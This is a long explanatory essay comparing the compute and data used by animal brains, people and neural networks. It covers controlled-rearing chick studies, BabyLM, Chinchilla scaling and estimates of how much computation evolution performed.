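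Even on a matched task, the compute totals for a bee and a neural network count different work. A bee flies to get a good view of an object, and her total includes the computation this takes. A network given a well-framed photograph gets that view from the photographer, whose computation is left out of the network's total.

### Chicks and networks with the same childhood

The past experience of Zhang's bees was largely unknown. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids that problem by raising newborn chicks in chambers where the researchers control everything the chicks see. Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent, so an experiment can begin with the first thing they see.

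In Wood's 2013 experiment, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with screens for two of its walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle while the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chick was correct if it spent more time near the familiar one. This is hard to do by comparing images, because turning one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other object does. The chicks still did well from all eleven new angles.

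*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts chicks' learning with that of machine learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled pictures. To test whether the contrast is real, the laboratory rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine and recorded the view from a camera on a simulated animal's head as it moved around. In the first such experiment, described in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), convolutional networks trained on these recordings learned to recognize the object from new angles.

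Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they have a helpful assumption about pictures built in. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, repeated the test with vision transformers, which lack this assumption and are reputed to need enormous amounts of data. Each network trained on 80,000 unlabeled images from one of the four versions of the chamber. Training adjusted the network to produce similar internal descriptions of views less than a third of a second apart, because what a chick sees at one moment is usually still there at the next.

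The transformers did as well as the chicks or better. A second type of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the video, also matched the chicks. A convolutional network trained in the same way beat both, by 7 and 20 percent. Transformers of every size did better with more images, and the larger ones needed no more images than the smaller ones to do well.

A chick that walks around a single object sees many different images of it, so one object provides many examples. The 80,000 images equal a little over two hours of viewing at ten frames a second, but the network went through them 100 times, processing eight million in all. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming it learns ten times a second and sleeps half the time. At that rate it would take in about three million in a week, less than half the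 network's total. They did not try to match the number of images or the compute, so the experiment is evidence about data, not about efficiency in FLOP.

The final test was also easier for the networks. A network can't walk towards an object, so the researchers added a last layer and trained it, with labels, to tell the two objects apart. In the main test, they trained that layer on both objects from eleven of the twelve angles, then tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had never seen the second object before testing began and received no labels. The researchers partly answered this objection by showing that transformers whose last layer was trained on only one angle still equalled the chicks, and that a version with no labels beat chance.

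The remaining difference is that the networks learned from recordings, while each chick chose where to go and what to look at. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) removed this difference by placing artificial agents in the virtual chamber and letting them learn by moving around. The agents developed a preference for the object, much like imprinting, but they were far worse than the chicks at recognizing it, and most recognized it only from angles close to those they had seen. A network can evidently learn from a chick's visual experience once someone has collected it, but these agents were much worse than chicks at gathering useful experience in a similar environment.

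The task also isn't neutral, because chicks evolved to do exactly what it tests, which is to recognize the first thing they see. This may give them an advantage that has nothing to do with how well they learn.

### People and networks learning new shapes

People are harder to match with networks, because no laboratory can control what they have seen since birth. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, therefore used invented objects. A program that imitates the growth and evolution of living things produced three families of lumpy shapes, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. Twelve people and six networks had to learn to identify the families from 36 training pictures.

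The researchers matched as much of the procedure as they could. People and networks went through the same 36 pictures six times, with feedback after each answer. Each round ended with a test on 51 new pictures, without feedback. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, so that they had little time to study it. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a rough stand-in for an adult's experience of objects.

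The networks needed about as little data as the people did. This was unexpected, because an earlier study by Michael Lee and James DiCarlo had found that networks were worse than people at learning new objects from one or a few examples. But the networks improved differently. People's scores on new pictures rose together with their scores on the training pictures, while the networks got better at the training pictures first and at the new ones only later. Huber and colleagues call this delay a generalisation lag, and it can't be seen from final scores alone.

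The sample of people is small. The researchers excluded five of the twelve, mostly because they showed no sign of learning, and this raises the human average. "Equal data" covers only the 36 pictures, because the people's prior exposure to images is unknown, although the networks' is fully documented.

The study did not compare compute, and equal data doesn't imply equal compute. ResNet-50, one of the six networks, needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to learn from one picture of this size. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that the picture is on the screen, about 12,000 times as many. Much of the brain's activity goes to breathing, posture and unrelated thoughts, and nobody knows what share to subtract.

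### A checklist

A comparison on a matched task deserves more trust the more of these conditions it meets:

1. **The task is new but not alien.** The animal has the senses and movements for it, and natural selection didn't already solve it.
2. **Earlier experience is on record** for both learners, including a network's pre-training.
3. **Each learner can look in its own way.** An animal that normally moves to see is free to move, and the researchers say who framed the network's pictures.
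4. **Both take the same test,** with the same number of choices, the same feedback and no extra practice for one side.
5. **Scores are close, and the learning curves are available.** If one learner is more accurate, its extra compute may have paid for the accuracy.
6. **The totals cover the same stage.** The cost of a choice goes with the cost of a choice, and the cost of learning with the cost of learning.
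7. **The network's operations come from its own architecture,** and the brain's come with a range.
8. **The gap is wider than that range.** For a brain, this usually means a factor of more than a hundred.

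## Separating compute from data

Learners with similar compute totals can reach them in very different ways. DeepSeek-V3's training total is about three times the central estimate for a human lifetime, but a person gets there with many more connections and much less language:

| | Person | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Synapses or parameters | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
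| Words or tokens | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| FLOP per word or token | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The brain does more than 20,000 times as much computing per word it encounters as the model does, though much of that goes to seeing, moving and breathing. The two rank close together by total compute, even though the model learned from about 75,000 times as much text.

### Counting words

Michael Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and a little over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds about ten million a year, so a 20-year-old who reads a lot may have taken in 400 million. Children who grow up around little talk hear perhaps a tenth as much, or some 30 million words by age 20 if they don't read. Researchers often use a round figure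 of 10⁸ words.

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A frontier model therefore receives 10⁵ to 10⁶ times as much language as a person. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

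Frank points out that even the children who hear the least language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### Adding the senses

Children also see, hear and touch things, while most language models learn mainly from text. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data a four-year-old has received through the eyes. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 10¹⁵ bytes. A text collection of 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, is about a fiftieth of that size.

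LeCun's rate of 80 bits a second per fibre was probably too high. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second might add only a fifth to what the first sends. With these corrections, a child receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes by age 12. The largest text collections that developers have disclosed contain about 4 × 10¹³ tokens, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at roughly 4 bits per token. This reverses the gap, with the child receiving about 15 times as much data as the model.

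Patel counts the same experience in tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, which still leaves the person 100 to 10,000 times behind. That is roughly 25 to 250 tokens per waking second, whereas the retinal figure, converted at 4 bits per token, is about three million. The two differ so much because most of what the eye sends is redundant. Someone who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits and learns almost nothing. There is no agreed way to discount this redundancy, and whether the gap shrinks or vanishes depends on the discount. A fair count would also include the images and video that some frontier models train on.

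The abilities of people born blind count against any explanation that relies on the volume of sensory data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks vision supplies more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, though he gives the figure from memory. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where a task needs the missing sense. Patel makes the same objection and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

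Neither of them cites a study, but the point about blindness is hard to dispute. If removing 99 percent of the bits leaves general intelligence intact, those bits can't be what makes up for the missing trillions of tokens. Sensory experience could still matter. A blind child handles objects, walks into furniture and finds out what happens when a cup tips over, while a text-only model has to work these things out from descriptions. Access to language matters too, since deaf children who get neither speech nor signing in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language.

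### Does capacity track data?

One condition of Cannell's rule is that a learner's capacity should be roughly proportional to its data, with both measured in bits. He reasons that a learner with too little capacity has to discard information, while one that can hold all its data can, at worst, memorize everything and interpolate between examples. He thinks that brains and leading networks both follow this pattern.

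He estimates a brain's capacity by multiplying its number of synapses by about 5 bits, and its data by multiplying the rate of sensory input by the length of the learning period. For language models, he counts 16 or 32 bits per parameter and about 10 bits per token.

| Learner | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) | Data ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁵ | 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100 |
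| Lizard | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 100 |
| Cat | 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 1 |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 5 |
| Human | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹³ | 5 |

Capacity and data rise together, but the ratio between them varies by a factor of a thousand. Some of this correlation is expected because animals with larger brains take longer to mature, and a longer childhood provides more data regardless of the brain's capacity.

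Newer models fit less well. The smallest version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits each, and it trained on roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits of text. Its ratio of training bits to parameter bits is over 1,000, because Meta trained a small model for a long time to make it cheap to run.

Cannell's entry for the language areas of the human brain shows how widely estimates of the data can vary. He assigns these areas a tenth of the brain's capacity, or 10¹⁴ bits, and puts their data at between 6 × 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits. The low figure counts the words a person hears, reads and thinks by age 30, which he estimates at 3 × 10⁹, or about 6 × 10⁹ tokens. With the low figure, the language areas have around 1,700 bits of capacity for each bit of data, and the claimed proportion is off by three orders of magnitude. With Frank's highest count, which leaves out inner speech, it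 would be off by four.

The high figure gives a ratio of 10, the same as for the whole brain, because Cannell assumes that the language areas receive as much input per neuron as the rest of the brain. This assumes that data is proportional to capacity, so the match is not evidence for the claim. The low figure isn't a fair test either, because language areas also receive signals about what the person is seeing and doing. The entry is therefore compatible with almost any relationship between capacity and data.

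Blindness is a better test. If it removes 99 percent of a person's sensory data, the ratio of data to capacity falls from 10 to 0.1, but ability doesn't fall nearly as much. At least for human brains, then, keeping data in proportion to capacity doesn't seem to matter much.

### How much data sheer size can save

Larger networks need fewer examples to reach the same performance, so the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses might explain why people need so little text. The standard formula for this trade-off comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of the models they went on to build was Chinchilla, which gave the formula its name:

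L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

Suppose a developer has divided a fixed compute budget between parameters and data in the best possible way. Shifting a little compute from one to the other then makes no difference to the loss, which requires

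α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Solving for the ratio gives

D′/D = (1 + β/α)^(−1/β).

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 0.12, so a network of unlimited size would still need about an eighth of the data.

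In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the original data from a published chart and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a ratio of 0.14, or about a seventh. E, A and B cancel out of the calculation. β has limited influence, because for any given α the saving cannot exceed a factor of e^(1/α), about 18 with the corrected value. A thousandfold saving would require α below 0.145.

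Most of the saving comes early, and it takes a lot of extra compute. The corrected constants give these figures for a model that has to reach the same loss with more parameters:

| Parameters | Data needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 100% | 1× |
| 10 times as many | 29% | 3× |
| 100 times as many | 19% | 19× |
| 1,000 times as many | 16% | 160× |
| Unlimited | 14% | unlimited |

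Patel estimates that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters and a brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger and would need about a quarter as much data.

The corrected formula clearly does not describe people. With a person's numbers, it predicts a loss of about 3.7 for a network with 2 × 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 2 × 10⁸ tokens. A compute-optimal network with 54 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens would do as well, and it would be less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

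### What the formula leaves out

That calculation takes the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it, because a person has only about one word of data per million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five of Hoffmann's models with the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, because the formula fitted them so badly. Some had losses up to 70 percent higher than models with similar compute budgets, for reasons nobody has established.

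The formula also assumes that parameters and data reduce the loss independently. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on more than 500 training runs and found that it fails most where size and data are most out of balance. Its version of the formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power, k, before adding E. The derivation still works because k cancels out, but the fitted exponents change. The ratio is 0.13 on one of the paper's two main sets of runs and 0.37 on the other, where unlimited size would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of three. These results support Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't rescue the argument.

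His starting point matters more, because the factor of seven or eight applies only to a model whose developer balanced size and data to minimize training compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the original advice on this balance is robust, but developers often ignore it to make a model cheaper to run. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the corrected formula implies that a network of unlimited size could reach the same loss with 9 × 10¹⁰ tokens instead of 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 170 times fewer, although this estimate also relies on extrapolation. The smaller number is still about 450 times what a person hears by age 20.

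All of these runs trained similar networks from random weights on text alone. The constants could be quite different for a learner that starts with useful structure, learns from better data or uses another algorithm. So size alone can't explain human sample efficiency, but these runs don't show whether starting structure, data or the algorithm does.

### What 100 million words can teach a network

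BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well a network can learn language from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the main English track and up to 10 million in a smaller one. Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to about ten passes through the text.

Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little data. The BLiMP test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the competition's models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Wilcox (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the first competition, but adds that the successful models did not learn in a way that is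 plausible for a child.

Other abilities lag behind. The 2025 models scored below people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and another study found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognizing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list ten leading entries from the September 2026 10-million-word leaderboard, including two that their own AI research system developed. The ten entries scored from 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP, where guessing gets 50. On questions about everyday physical actions they scored from 36 to 41 percent, where guessing gets 37.5.

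These models differ most from a child in picking up new tasks on the spot. The organisers looked into testing models with a prompt containing no examples, instead of training them further for each task. They dropped the idea because models trained on so little text don't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what a person hears by age 20. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) still lists in-context learning as an open problem.

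The competition also bears on two of Frank's explanations for children's efficiency, that they connect words to what they see and that they learn through conversation. No entry trained on pictures as well as text has beaten the organisers' baseline models, and no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence against either explanation. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, the picture track had only one entry in 2025, and the way the organisers supplied the images may have held models back.

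BabyLM models train on about as many words as a child hears, but with far less compute than a child's brain uses. One of the organisers' baselines, with 120 million parameters, used roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP to process about 1.6 billion tokens. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 4 × 10²³ FLOP by age 13, several hundred thousand times as much. In 2024, when entrants could repeat their data without limit, entries that used more compute tended to score higher. After the competition limited repetition, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and score in the text-only tracks. The competition therefore can't show how much a learner with a brain's compute could learn from 100 million words.

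### A better start, or a better algorithm?

Patel concludes from the scaling formula that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". He rejects the reply that evolution did our pre-training, partly because the genome is too small to store a trained network. He also argues that models don't learn new skills quickly even after full pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But to teach a pre-trained model one office skill, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples, and the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

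An essay on the forum LessWrong took the opposite view in 2026. Its author argued that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons between people who have already learned a great deal and networks that start from nothing. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours has had some 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Pre-trained models can be quick as well, and will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing it once. (That kind of learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it is usually gone by the next conversation.)

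The essay's main evidence about how prior knowledge helps people learn is a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues. They built a simple video game with platforms, ladders, keys and monsters, then made versions that hid the familiar cues. Some versions replaced the recognizable objects with plain blocks. Others used a background texture to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, or turned the whole game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. When the main object cues were hidden together, people's finishing time rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Many players moved almost at random and resorted to memorizing what had worked. An artificial agent, tested on a smaller version, was mostly unaffected because it had never relied on knowing what a ladder is for.

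People's speed in new games depends on what they already know, but the slowdown was only about tenfold, far less than the gaps that Patel describes. The players still had other advantages, such as knowing that objects continue to exist when out of sight, so tenfold is a lower limit on what prior knowledge contributes. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tested a program with built-in ideas about objects, physics and goals, and it learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. Byrnes objected that this isn't deep learning and so can't show that deep learning is efficient. But the result suggests that a good enough starting point can make up for a lot of missing practice.

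The essay's second explanation is that brains learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what happens next, and use it to practise in imagination. Two systems show how much real experience this can save.

EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns to predict how a game will respond to each action. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions and simulates where they lead, using most of its computation on the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved model to learn more from them. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times that of a human tester. It beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on the other 11, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Private Eye*, which rewards long exploration, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for the human.

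Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside it. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. VPT, which Cannell had compared with a cat, learned from 28 times as many hours of recordings. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what it could about the effects of actions when only 100 of its 2,500 hours included the players' key presses.

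These systems save data by computing more. Repeating text does the same, and works almost as well as new text for up to about four passes. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method in which a model writes variations on its own training documents, also uses more compute to save data. If the brain works in a similar way, its huge compute per word is what lets it learn from so little data.

Byrnes doubts that imagined practice should count as saving data when comparing people with machines. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games from about 40 million games against itself. Later work showed that it could have learned the rules from a tiny fraction of those games and simulated the rest internally. Byrnes still considers the 40 million important, because a person who replays a memory or a chess game usually stops paying attention to the world, so imagination replaces sensory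 data instead of adding to it. This seems right for counting experience, but it matters less for comparing compute, because the brain's total covers every second, including time spent daydreaming.

Byrnes's main reply is that if the comparison is unfair because teenagers already have years of experience when they learn to drive, then developers should be able to give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be much easier than what self-driving companies do now. Nobody has done it, and Byrnes takes this as evidence that no existing algorithm can. He suspects that the missing algorithm would need less compute as well as less data, and guesses that a single gaming chip could be enough to train a human-level system.

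The essay's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for continual learning and navigation, but expected them to need more compute. The author also blamed the small computers in cars. A Tesla's computer can hold roughly 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the number of synapses in a brain, and the Llama 3 calculation shows that a network this small can need far more data than a large one. The author gave a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience, but it would need over a thousand times more memory than the car now has.

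## Deciding how much of evolution's compute to count

People need so little data partly because of what they already know, and some of that knowledge, or the ability to acquire it quickly, comes from evolution. Anyone comparing compute budgets has to decide whether to include evolution's computation in the human total. This choice makes more difference than any other, because it can raise the human total from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

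### Cotra's sum

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the rate at which all nervous systems compute at a typical moment. She uses three inputs:

- Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to the point where animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.
- For the population, she takes the number of nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Estimates run from 10²⁰ to 10²² worms, and she uses 10²¹.
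- *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she gives each worm 10⁴ FLOP/s.

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Scott Alexander mistakenly gave this figure as 10⁴⁵ in his 2026 retrospective. Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹. Alexander's 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives the same total, but assumes a tenth as many animals as Cotra does, each computing ten times as fast. The wrong number may come from a separate estimate of 10⁴⁵ based on sunlight.

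### Why tiny animals dominate

A human brain computes about 10¹¹ times as fast as a nematode's nervous system, but there are about 1.4 × 10¹¹ nematodes for every person. The two populations therefore compute at similar rates today, 10²⁵ FLOP/s for nematodes and 7 × 10²⁴ for people. For most of the past, people contributed almost nothing, because our species has existed for only about a two-thousandth of the time since the first neurons. The human population was also much smaller for most of that period. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put it at under ten million before agriculture, which gives at most 10²² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' rate.

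Insects are more likely to match the total compute of nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom count 10¹⁹ insects. If each had 50 million synapses, like a fruit fly, insects would compute about fifty times as much as nematodes, at Cotra's rate of roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. But most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. If each insect had half a million synapses, like a fruit fly larva, insects would compute about half as much as nematodes. Alexander's remark that all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error is therefore too strong.

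Cotra's rate per worm is also low compared with other estimates. Cannell counts 100 updates per synapse per second, which would raise the total to 10⁴³ FLOP. The middle parameters that gave the honey bee 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would give a worm 3 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for firing decisions, and raise the total to 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom assume that all animals together have 10²⁵ neurons and that evolution took a billion years. With their simplest neuron model, which uses 1,000 FLOP/s, the total is 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

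On the other hand, most of these animals were not our ancestors. Cotra uses the population of a whole phylum as a stand-in for the ancestral population, but any one ancestral species would have been far smaller. A species of a trillion worm-like animals would have computed a billionth as much, reducing the total to 10³². That count is too narrow, because other species shaped our ancestors by eating them, feeding them and competing with them. But it is hard to see why the compute used to evolve the human brain should include that of every worm.

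### Turning sunlight into operations

Another way to limit the estimate is to calculate how much computing the Earth's energy could have powered. The researcher Ege Erdil started from about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year and Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, that energy could erase 10⁴⁷ bits a year. He then cut the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because a FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the minimum, most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth's surface is about a hundred times hotter than space. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

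Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a living person. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP. Dividing the whole body's energy use by the same rate gives about 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. They estimate 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the body's, and treat both as upper bounds because the average joule that reaches the Earth surely produces less computation than a joule in a human brain. Their best guesses are far lower, around 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

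The bounds are less firm than they look. A billion years of sunlight delivers 4 × 10³³ joules, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's efficiency. Reducing that to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP means counting only about one joule in three million. Cotra's total requires counting one in two million, so including slightly more of the energy would remove the conflict.

Energy use is a better argument against the highest estimates. If 10²⁵ neurons each used as much power as a human neuron, together they would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than ten times what all the world's plants and algae capture from the sun. Insect neurons are smaller and need less power, but Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high count is probably still too high.

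### The missing environment

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that nobody could rerun evolution by simulating neurons alone. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so the simulation must also include the animal's environment. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network.

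How much compute the environment adds depends on the world being simulated. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and mentions a weather supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running one copy of Minecraft, or one simulation of the atmosphere on an older supercomputer, for a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, far less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP for neurons. But one copy of Minecraft can't hold 10²¹ worms. If each worm's surroundings needed even the lower of those amounts, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times as much as the neurons. A blogger whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

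Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic world is necessary. They think a designer could test for intelligence in a purpose-built artificial setting, perhaps with far less computing than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that would do and gave up. They noticed that the question had changed from what evolution took to what people guess it could have taken.

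This is a good objection to using 10⁴¹ as an estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution. It is weaker if the aim is to add up what nervous systems computed, since the lifetime figure for a person also leaves out their physical surroundings and other people.

### A wasteful search, and perhaps a lucky one

Natural selection was not a directed search for intelligence. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and Cotra thinks they were much larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy measure of intelligence, because a clever animal can still die in a flood. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites, and that mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Bigger brains also use more energy and mature more slowly, so selection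 often works against them.

An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but nobody knows how much compute that would save. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10¹⁶ FLOP, about what one honey bee's brain computes in ten days.

The record of AI so far suggests that training can take far less compute than evolution used. Cotra pointed out that training DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar took less compute than all nervous systems perform in a second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals. If nervous systems together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, even Grok 4's training took less compute than they perform in a minute.

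Luck, by contrast, could raise the estimate. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we can learn less than it seems from the fact that evolution produced us, because of an observation selection effect. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million. The inhabitants of that planet will still find that it evolved, because nobody is on the others to notice that it didn't. If those were the odds, rerunning evolution until it produced intelligence should be expected to take a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

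Whether to make such a correction depends partly on an unsettled philosophical question. On one view, the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories that imply many observers, including the theory that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to settling the matter with so little reference to biology. On the main alternative views, evidence from fossils and living animals matters more. Shulman argues in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately, from a common ancestor something like a flatworm. Reaching their level of intelligence is therefore probably not very hard, unless the ancestor's nervous system was itself unlikely to evolve. But the last step, from a crow's or a chimpanzee's level to ours, happened once and could still be hard.

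Erdil's correction for luck was at most six orders of magnitude. He also argued that the correction may be unnecessary if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because they would have come too quickly to have needed a string of improbable steps.

### Three rules for the accounts

The simplest rule is to count none of evolution's compute toward a learner's total. The best argument for this rule is Steven Byrnes's analogy with programming. The genome is like the code of a learning program. It specifies the layout of the brain, the rules by which synapses change and what counts as a reward. A lifetime is like a training run, and natural selection is like the programmer who revises the code between runs. GPT-3's training total leaves out the computation done by the brains of the people who wrote its code, so a person's total should leave out evolution. The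 analogy fits language well, because a baby of any ancestry can learn Mandarin or English, and neither language is encoded in DNA.

The opposite rule counts all of evolution's compute toward the learner's total. The best argument for it is that a newborn is already the product of a very long search, so childhood resembles fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an already trained model a little further. Alexander applied this argument to data, saying that our training set is everything that any of our ancestors ever encountered. This would explain why people learn from so few examples.

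Fine-tuning is a poor description of human childhood, though. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts with all its trained parameters, whereas no animal passes its synapses on to its young. A model can also do much of its job before fine-tuning begins, while a newborn child can't talk or walk. Fine-tuning is a better match for a foal, which walks within hours of birth, so the right analogy depends on the ability as well as the species.

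Counting all of evolution's compute also makes the totals useless for ranking learners, because every living species has the same 600 million years of nervous systems behind it. A roundworm's total becomes 10⁴¹ + 10¹¹ and a person's becomes 10⁴¹ + 10²⁴, which are the same number for any practical purpose.

A middle option is to count only the compute needed to find the inherited structure again, leaving out whatever evolution wasted. According to Astral Codex Ten, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who criticizes Cotra's whole approach, took a similar view of training when pressed. He thought it should be compared to something between evolution, which is blind chance, and a childhood, in which an intelligent system learns as much as it can from its data.

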